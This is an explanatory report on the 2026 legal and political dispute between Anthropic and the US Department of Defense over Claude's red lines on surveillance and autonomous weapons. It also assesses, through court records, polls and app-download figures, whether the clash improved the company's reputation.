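# When Public Conflict with Governments Improves an AI Company's Reputation

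## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that also campaigns for AI safety. Its main product is Claude, a large language model that answers questions, writes software and, when connected to other programs, carries out tasks with little supervision. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) publicly disagreed over what the military may do with the model. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Around the same time, Claude became the most downloaded free app in the United States.

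The dispute therefore brought the company both a severe penalty and a burst of popularity. Anyone judging such a dispute, whether a director, a regulator, a journalist or someone considering a job offer, needs to know how the penalty compares with the gain in popularity and whether the company meant what it said. Both judgments depend on what happened and in what order. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out a chronology that the two sides mostly did not contest.

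### The contract and the two red lines

Relations were good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the public's. It could use Claude for tasks such as analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and strikes its targets without a person making the decision. These were the company's red lines, uses of its product that it said it would not permit for any customer.

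Anthropic could enforce its usage restrictions only through the contract. The company cannot see what the military types into Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Officials have since worded the demand in several ways, but it is usually called an "all lawful purposes" clause. Such a clause lets a government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the company's own restrictions, so it makes a difference only where the law permits something the company forbids. Anthropic thought surveillance was such a case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes new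 kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, Anthropic objected because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for the task, given the consequences of a mistake.

Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions and kept these two. From early December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. The tone was respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In public, both sides hardened their positions. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Later that month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the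 same subject with the *New York Times*. Meanwhile, newspapers were reporting on the negotiations, citing unnamed sources.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he said, the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

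### The refusal and the punishment

Amodei refused on February 26. In a public statement, he accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using the technology of this "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Agencies that depended on it, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and forbade any company doing business with the military from having commercial dealings with Anthropic.

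Agencies began to comply the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

A supply chain risk designation is a US government finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it can bar the supplier from defense work. In 2010, Congress created the older of the two powers that Hegseth used, out of concern that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The journalist Roger Parloff, in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), called its use against Anthropic unprecedented. The formal letters, dated March 3, reached the company on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

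### The Pentagon's argument

The government's case is better than the social media posts make it look. Michael set it out in a four-page memorandum on March 2. He argued that a military that builds a model into its planning and intelligence work has to know that the model will work when needed, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses holds "an operational veto". He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials that they would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive who later asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a live military operation, although Amodei assured the Pentagon before the punishment that the company did not object to that use.

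The worry is greater because nobody can inspect a language model part by part. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (2026). A supplier that disapproved of how the military used its product might train that disapproval into the next version, and the military might not notice until something failed.

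The dispute also raises the question of who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress writes the laws that limit them both, but Amodei was not elected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the department and decline its business, but objected to a mission-critical vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. Some critics of the designation accept part of this argument. An analysis published by Lawfare, a national security law site, found serious legal faults in Trump's and Hegseth's actions but conceded that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

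All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and the courts never prevented that. Lin's March 2026 injunction expressly left the department free to drop Claude by lawful means. The dispute is over the measures that went further. The government's lawyers said that an ordinary decision not to buy would leave Claude inside products that other contractors supply. Lin replied that Michael had not raised this problem in his memorandum, and that procurement rules already seem to restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. The government conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

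Officials' conduct is also only partly consistent with the argument. They threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, told it a deal was close the day after designating it, and from April discussed using its new model, Mythos, in government cybersecurity work. A department can want a product while distrusting its maker, so none of this refutes the concern about reliability. But it counts heavily against the stronger claim that officials believed Anthropic might sabotage its own software.

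### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon sent two letters because it used two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law firm A&O Shearman describes this designation as the broader of the two (*DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*). Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in San Francisco over § 3252 and the two social media orders, and one in Washington over § 4713.

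On March 26 Lin suspended the measures before her. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In the final rulings, Lin found for Anthropic on August 27 on every claim except that Trump had exceeded presidential powers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation on September 25 by two votes to one.

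Part of the split comes from the statutes' wording. Section 3252 addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, maliciously build unwanted functions into it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacking. A company that openly states its terms and refuses to change them does neither. She thought that if stubbornness in a negotiation could make a supplier an adversary, the statute would no longer limit the secretary at all.

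The 2018 act has a similar list but ends it with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "subvert". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains how broadly the majority read that word. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" in the neutral sense of skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow. The test is therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier that limits what its model will do for the military meets it even without bad motives.

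Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She read the same words, alongside the act's legislative history, as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable immediately becomes a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026) makes a related complaint in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The objection has force, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that also includes sabotage and malicious code. However, the majority was interpreting a different text from the one Lin read, and to that extent both courts could be right.

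Lin's ruling and the D.C. Circuit's are harder to reconcile on the facts. In April the D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Lin had treated this question as settled by unrebutted evidence. She concluded that the company has no access to an installed model and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. By the time of her final ruling, the government had stopped claiming otherwise and spoke only of "poisoned" future versions. The D.C. Circuit majority looked at what Anthropic trains into a model before handing it over. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at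 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with it on a fix.

The rulings conflict most sharply over free speech. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for criticizing it, so Lin asked whether officials would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. She concluded that they would not have. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and cleared it for secret work. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute was in the newspapers. Michael also wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority reviewed the same events and found that the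 Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential.

The timing gives the majority some support. Lin emphasized that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had set the date and the penalty on February 24 and tied both to the contract term. However, government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what contract it signed, and Lin took this as an admission that signing would not have prevented the punishment. Michael's complaint about the press is also hard to explain if publicity played no part.

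Beyond the lawsuit, the answer affects whether Anthropic lost anything by speaking out. If Lin is right, the company was blacklisted because it spoke out, and might have lost only one customer by refusing quietly. If the majority is right, Anthropic would have lost just as much by staying silent, so it had nothing further to lose by making its case in public.

The judges also differed over procedure. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic of the accusations and heard its reply before acting, since no emergency prevented this. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that § 3252 and its regulations require, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not be enough. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment that should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced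 the result. In the § 4713 case, the majority was satisfied that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still open on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favoring the executive. These cases are suggestive, but three is a small number to forecast from.

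In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's August judgment, the press expected the government to keep contesting the case.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic has a judgment blocking the § 3252 designation and both social media orders, but the § 4713 designation still bars the department and its contractors from installing Claude in the Pentagon's systems. That designation does not bind the rest of the government. Nobody had issued the separate order that would extend an exclusion under the 2018 act to other agencies as of the spring, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

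### What a company can gain, and how to judge it

A reputational payoff is a gain in customers, staff, investors or political standing that a company would not have had without the clash. Anthropic was already growing before February 2026, so gains it would have made anyway do not count.

Each of these audiences offers something different. Customers bring revenue but can leave as quickly as they came. Engineers and researchers decide where to work. Investors supply capital and care about the company's prospects, which a hostile government can damage. Political allies (legislators, advocacy groups, former officials) can offer protection, and the court files are early evidence of who came forward. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. So did 149 former judges, former service secretaries, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato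 Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. But signing a brief takes little effort, and many of these people were defending a legal principle they would have defended for any company.

The following five questions are for anyone judging a dispute of this kind. They are best taken in order, because the size of a gain depends on whose behavior is measured, and it is hard to assess a company's sincerity before knowing what the company lost by taking its stand.

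1. Who rewards the company? An audience that applauds may have nothing to spend, and one with money to spend may be frightened off.
2. What did it gain? This takes a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened to downloads, hiring or sales without the clash.
3. What did it pay? Losses that a company predicts in court differ from losses it suffers. Anthropic warned that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but Lin suspended most of them within weeks.
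4. Was the stand credible? Anthropic's two restrictions were older than the quarrel, and Amodei defended them in private emails as well as in public. Michael, for his part, accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations.
5. What does the payoff do to later conduct? A company that profits from keeping one promise may keep the next, or it may learn to choose the promises that draw a crowd. Its competitors are watching too, and they have seen both the downloads and the blacklist.

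## Who rewards a company for opposing a government

When a company defies a government, observers can often predict who will approve before any sales figures exist, because surveys and donation records show how people lean. Forecasters also have to consider what each audience can do for the company. For example, a retired voter who hates surveillance and has never used a chatbot may side with Anthropic without benefiting it.

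### Four reasons to reward a company

Some people reward a company because they agree with its cause. Buying from it for that reason is called a buycott, the opposite of a boycott. In *Values and visibility* (2026), the business researchers Hou and Poliquin distinguish buyers who act on their own ideology from buyers who want to signal something to their peers. Both motives can apply to chatbots, because people use them alone but can post a screenshot of a canceled ChatGPT subscription.

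A clash also brings a company free publicity. People cannot reward a company they have never heard of, and most do not know where companies stand. In experiments on American voters, Panagopoulos et al. (2020) found that partisans usually do not know which corporations support which party. When the researchers told them, it substantially affected their choices as consumers, especially among strong partisans. News coverage of a clash also tells people where a company stands, and a little-known company has more to gain from it than a famous one. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in mid-March, two weeks after the blacklisting. Only 47% had heard of Anthropic, against 74% for OpenAI. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to know Anthropic's name, twice the gap for OpenAI. The dispute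 may have caused some of that difference, but there is no earlier survey to compare it with.

The third reason is contrast with a rival that complied. Some social media users responded to OpenAI's Pentagon deal by calling for people to drop ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Digiday, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% after the deal. Those uninstalls could still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. One young man told pollsters that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal." Part of the apparent reward for one company is therefore a boycott of another, and the company that opposed the government does not control whether its rival gives people a reason to leave.

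Finally, people may sympathize with a company that they think the government has punished unfairly. Someone can think Anthropic was wrong about autonomous weapons and still object to blacklisting it. In practice, though, this sympathy is hard to separate from agreement with the company. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate panel that funds the military, complained in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) that the designation weakened free enterprise, and also called the red lines "commonsense policies".

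Polling gives little sign that sympathy for Anthropic spread far beyond people who already agreed with its position. On February 25, the day before Amodei's refusal, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used. Among respondents who knew of the dispute, 50% called penalizing Anthropic government overreach. That share should have been higher if many people who opposed company restrictions had also objected to the penalty. However, the penalty was still only a threat that day, and sympathy may have grown once it was imposed. In a later survey with open-ended questions, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words*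 (2026), some respondents treated the blacklisting as validation of the company.

### What happened after earlier corporate stands

Most research on companies' political stands concerns social questions such as gun control or transgender rights. The broadest study of investors' reactions is *Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (Bhagwat, Warren and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 293 actions by 149 companies in 39 industries, found the first news report of each, and measured how the company's shares responded. On average, investors reacted badly. They saw such stands as a sign that managers were moving resources away from profit and toward something risky.

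Results vary widely around the average, mostly depending on who agrees with the company. In figures presented by Warren (2023), the stand fitted the views of customers, employees and legislators in 29% of cases; in these, shares rose by 0.71% and annual sales grew by about 12%. In another 12.3%, the stand went against those views, and shares fell by 2.45% while sales shrank by about 4%. Most cases were mixed. When a company had its customers and one of the other two groups on its side, its share price did not suffer and its cash flow increased, according to a summary by the University of Oregon, where one of the researchers works.

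These findings could be used to forecast the effects of a clash, because anyone could gather the necessary information beforehand. The researchers estimated customers' politics from a large survey, employees' from campaign finance records and legislators' from a public database of elected officials. If Anthropic's customers and staff mostly agreed with its red lines in February 2026, while the officials it dealt with did not, the findings would predict more revenue and little harm to investors. But they would probably understate the danger from officials, because the study looked at legislators, who may one day vote for an unwelcome law. Hegseth was a customer as well as an official, and he went from an ultimatum to a blacklisting in three days.

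The share price also held up when a company explained how its stand was good for business, or when it acted as part of a coalition. Officials find it harder to punish a whole industry than one firm. But an AI company that joins a coalition is likely to attract fewer of its competitors' customers. If OpenAI had refused the Pentagon's terms too, angry ChatGPT users would have had less reason to move to Claude. Yashoda Bhagwat, who led the study, told TCU Magazine in *High-stakes Stances* that consumers also notice when a company stays silent while its competitors speak up, so a rival can suffer from the comparison without signing a controversial contract.

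Evidence on shoppers is more precise but covers fewer cases. In *The effects of CEO activism* (2023), Hou and Poliquin used mobile phone locations to count visits to stores whose chief executives had backed gun control after two mass shootings. Visits fell by 3%. UCLA Anderson Review adds that visits hardly changed in heavily Democratic counties, so the executives annoyed conservatives without attracting liberals. Conservatives began returning after about four weeks. Hou and Poliquin put the lost sales at $800 million to $1.1 billion, about 0.2% of Walmart's annual revenue.

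Goya, a large Latin American food brand, had the opposite experience. Its chief executive praised President Trump in July 2020, which set off a boycott and then a buycott. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022) tracked households' purchases in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*. Calls for a boycott dominated social media and the press, yet sales rose by 22%, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino consumers, Goya's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases. SciTechDaily reports that the first-time buyers came from Republican areas and did not keep buying, and that a modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks.

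In both cases most of the reaction came from one side and faded within about a month, but the two studies disagree about which side reacts. Conservative shoppers punished stores that backed gun control, and liberal shoppers did not reward them. With Goya, people who agreed with the company reacted much more strongly than people who did not, although anyone counting social media posts would have predicted a fall in sales. Perhaps conservatives were more responsive in these years, or perhaps Goya's supporters were defending a company under attack, while the stores that backed gun control had no similar defense. The second explanation would be evidence that sympathy was a motive, but two cases are not enough to settle the question.

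Neither case involved a government punishing a company, and researchers often leave out cases that come close. For example, *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets* examines 1,188 statements by the heads of 196 large American companies but excludes those aimed at a particular party or politician. Some of the most relevant cases are therefore missing from the data.

### Polls on the 2026 dispute

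The polls fill part of this gap, though they measure opinion rather than purchases, and several sponsors had their own positions on the issues. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safeguards, and its president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. The wording of the questions also made a large difference to the results, as the table shows.

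| Poll (2026) | Position favoring the company | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government disagrees | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| ITIF | AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| ITIF, only people aware of the dispute | Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach | 50% | 57% | 39% |
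| ITIF | The government should not use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 45% | 57% | 29% |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | Sides with Anthropic, not Hegseth | 47% | 78% | 14% |

The last row comes from Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), an online survey of 1,541 registered voters. The firm asked respondents to choose between Anthropic's rules to prevent misuse and Hegseth's view that AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions. Overall, 31% sided with Hegseth and 21% were unsure. Independents favored Anthropic 60% to 17%, and voters from military families favored it 44% to 35%. Among Republicans, 62% sided with Hegseth, although the firm describes support for Anthropic as holding across party lines.

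Republican support was 65% when the question was about a general principle, but 14% when it was about a quarrel with a named member of Trump's cabinet. Democratic support rose only from 73% to 78%, and total support fell by 20 points. Part of the shift may have come from differences between the two surveys, since Trump attacked Anthropic between them, and one sampled adults while the other sampled registered voters. Still, the politicians' involvement seems to have lost the company many Republican supporters and gained it few Democratic ones.

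More people were unsure when the question was plainer. In a poll for the *Economist* from March 6 to 9, YouGov (2026) asked 1,563 adults whether the military should be able to use AI tools "any way it wants" or whether AI companies should be able to restrict military use. Of these, 44% sided with the companies and 25% with the military, but 32% were not sure. This result is probably the better guide to what people think before anyone describes the dispute to them. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and 12% had heard a lot.

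Anthropic's red line on surveillance drew more support than its red line on weapons. Data for Progress surveyed 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8 for Demand Progress. Before answering the question on military use, respondents were told that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to AI to keep an advantage over countries like China and Russia, and that some companies objected to weapons that kill without human approval. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53% said the government should not be able to compel such access for military operations, while 66%, including 52% of Republicans, opposed compelling it for analyzing Americans' personal data. On weapons, people agree most readily that a human should decide. In a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 73% wanted military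 policy to require a human operator's approval before an AI system can kill, and 12% did not.

Support for limits on military AI can also weaken when people hear about a particular success. Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in late March and early April. When asked about the standoff, members of both parties praised Anthropic. But when told that AI had helped the military identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, more respondents supported this use than opposed it. Public support for a company's limits may therefore be less dependable during a war.

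The party gap is much smaller in reputation scores than in the question about Hegseth. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the most visible brands in America, and that Republicans and Democrats scored it within one point of each other. OpenAI ranked 68th, and its score was 12 points higher among Republicans than Democrats. People rating a brand don't have to choose between it and Trump's secretary of war, so many Republicans could side with Hegseth and still respect Anthropic. The small gap helps commercially, because favorites in 2026 tended to be politically neutral. The average party gap among the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to another Axios (2026) report on the ranking. The ranking cannot show that the clash improved Anthropic's reputation, because the company first appeared in it this year (The Washington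 Times, 2026).

### Does distrust of AI help a company that accepts limits?

The public was already wary of AI when Anthropic took its stand. Two weeks earlier, 58% of Americans had told YouGov (2026) that they had little or no trust in AI. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), a March survey, found that 59% wanted much more regulation of AI, compared with 44% for cryptocurrency, the next-highest industry. The public was still wary in October, when 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

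Such a public might plausibly warm to an AI company that admits its product has limits. In ITIF's survey, 75% of respondents agreed with Anthropic that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The surveillance red line also drew support from distrust of the government. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 61% had little or no trust that federal agencies would use AI surveillance without abusing it.

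However, distrust of AI does not explain who sided with Anthropic. In ITIF's poll, 73% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats doubted AI's reliability in war, yet Democrats were more than five times as likely as Republicans to choose Anthropic over Hegseth in the Change Research survey. If distrust were the main cause, support for Anthropic should have been much closer between the parties. A proper test would compare trusting and distrustful members of the same party.

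People who distrust AI may also distrust the companies that make it. When ITIF asked respondents whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose AI companies, 14% chose the military, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. In June, voters saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). Public support for limits therefore doesn't guarantee lasting goodwill toward a private company that sets them. Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) treats the dispute as a symptom of strained relations among AI companies, the government and the public.

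The people who worry about AI are also often not the people who buy it. Gallup found in 2025 that people who do not use AI were among the most pessimistic about its effect on national security. In YouGov's March poll, only 22% of adults used AI regularly, and 31% had never used it. Change Research found that 48% of women and 36% of men thought the company should decide how the military uses its technology, but Alvarez and colleagues found that women were about 12 points less likely than men to have heard of Anthropic. Distrust of AI makes a stand like Anthropic's easier to agree with. That agreement probably leads people to become customers mainly if they already use chatbots and can tell the companies apart, and Slingshot Strategies found that most of its respondents could not tell them apart.

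### Conditions that favor a payoff

Taken together, the studies and polls suggest that a reputational payoff is more likely under these conditions:

- Customers agree with the stand, and so do either the staff or the relevant officials. This has the best support, from the 293 cases that Bhagwat and colleagues studied.
- Opponents have little business to withdraw. The stores that backed gun control had many conservative shoppers to lose. Anthropic's defense contracts were perhaps 5% of its business, by an estimate from the writer Scott Alexander that appears in Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026).
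- The company is less famous than its main rival, so that the news introduces it to people who might like it. The experiments on partisan buyers support this only indirectly.
- A close substitute for the rival's product is available just as the rival does the opposite. ChatGPT's uninstalls fit this well, although they are a single case.
- The argument stays on the issue and away from party loyalty. A company can word its statements carefully, but it cannot stop a president from calling it "woke".
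- New customers have a reason to stay after the news moves on. Goya's apparently did not.

Being punished unfairly may also help a company's reputation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Goya's buycott has other explanations, and the people quoted in the interviews may have liked the red lines regardless of the punishment.

### From groceries to chatbots

Goya's supporters had to buy its food, while Anthropic's could download Claude for free in about a minute. The initial response to a company's stand should therefore be faster for a chatbot, and perhaps larger, but each new user has shown less commitment. Many can keep using ChatGPT as well and forget about Claude within a week. Those who stay may still leave after the next controversy, because switching again is just as easy.

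Other differences could make a gain more durable. Most people know what beans are like before they buy them, but someone who has only used ChatGPT may try Claude because of the clash and discover that it is better for their work. Whether they stay then depends mostly on the product. Conservatives returned to stores that were presumably convenient for them, whereas a chatbot user who has moved their files and routines to a new service may have less reason to go back. However, the effort of moving also discourages many people from switching in the first place.

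Hou and Poliquin studied chief executives who spoke about matters outside their core business, and a shopper learned nothing about a store's goods from its owner's opinion on guns. Anthropic's red lines, by contrast, concern what its own product may do. A user who worries about surveillance might take the refusal as a clue to how the company would treat their data. That is a practical reason to choose Claude, and it could outlast the anger at OpenAI. It is only a clue, because the Pentagon contract did not govern how Anthropic handles consumers' conversations.

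The retail studies are least useful for predicting what businesses will do. A business that buys an AI model for its staff has contracts, security reviews and software built around the model, and may also sell to the Pentagon. Its managers could admire the AI company's stand and still hesitate to depend on a supplier that the government has blacklisted.

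## Measuring whether customers came and stayed

Consumers could respond to the dispute within minutes, and Sensor Tower, Appfigures, Similarweb and Apptopia were already estimating how many people used each chatbot. These analytics firms extrapolate from samples of users and other signals because they have no access to Anthropic's records, and their results often disagree.

Four steps turn such estimates into a judgment about what a clash did for a company:

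1. Choose a measure that fits the question. Someone who wants to know about revenue learns little from downloads.
2. Build a baseline from the company's growth before the clash.
3. Remove other causes that fall in the same period, such as advertising and new features.
4. Check again months later. Goya's gain was brief, so figures from the first weekend cannot settle the question.

### What each measure shows and hides

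Headlines reported Claude's app store rank. Apple ranks free apps mainly by recent downloads, so a high rank means that an app is attracting more new installations than the apps below it. Rank does not show how many more, or whether people keep using the app. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports Sensor Tower figures showing that Claude rose from 124th on Apple's US chart on January 28 to first on February 28. On Google's Android store, Claude reached only fourth or fifth place around the same time.

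The clash's own effect on Claude's chart position is also unclear. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the app ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February and stayed in the top 10 afterward. If so, the clash raised it by a few places. But Lee reports that Claude climbed more than 20 places after February 22, which would mean it had fallen well out of the top 10 by then. The two reports may be based on different charts.

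Downloads are more informative than rank because they are actual quantities. They still include people who try an app once and forget it, and they miss anyone who uses the website. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% on February 28, doubling in two days. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9%, so a general increase in demand for chatbots can explain only a little of Claude's growth.

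On March 2, Americans downloaded Claude about 149,000 times and ChatGPT about 124,000 times, according to Appfigures estimates reported in AI News Hub's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026). Digital Today reports that Appfigures counted 1.1 million US downloads of Claude in February, or about 39,000 a day, so the March 2 figure was nearly four times February's daily average. Overtaking ChatGPT was less impressive than it sounds, because most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it.

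Daily users are the people who open an app on a given day. This measure is closer to real adoption than downloads are, although it combines newcomers with existing users who have started opening the app more often. During the download race, Claude still had far fewer daily users than ChatGPT. Similarweb estimated that 11.3 million people worldwide used the Claude app on March 2, against 250.5 million for ChatGPT, a ratio of 1 to 22. Sensor Tower put the ratio at 1 to 60. *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud* (Gold, CNN) cites Similarweb estimates of fewer than 2 million daily users for Claude and more than 20 million for ChatGPT, presumably in the United States alone. Because the estimates differ so much, an analytics firm's figures can safely be compared only with earlier figures from the same firm for the same countries.

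ChatGPT's US uninstalls rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before. Over the previous month, the average daily change had been 9%. Uninstalls then stayed high, averaging three times their earlier level through March 3. However, Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls. If one user in a thousand removes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means about four in a thousand. Some of those people will have kept using the website, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. Lee found that ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the US than the previous week.

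Percentage changes between single days can also mislead. ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 13% that Saturday, but they had risen by 14% on the Friday, so the fall took them back to about Thursday's level. Visits to ChatGPT's US website were 17% lower on Sunday, March 1, than on Monday, February 23, but some of that difference may be because many people use chatbots for work or school. Star ratings are even less reliable as a sign of lost business. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on the Saturday, but anyone with the app could leave one and keep using it.

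Paid subscriptions are the measure closest to revenue, but outsiders can see only some of them. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's revenue from in-app purchases rose by 28% on February 27 and 25% on February 28, or 60% over the two days. TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising* cites the data firm Indagari, which used consumers' card payments and found that OpenAI was still gaining paid subscribers rapidly despite the uninstalls. Anthropic said in early March that its number of paying customers had roughly doubled since early 2026, but that period includes two months before the clash.

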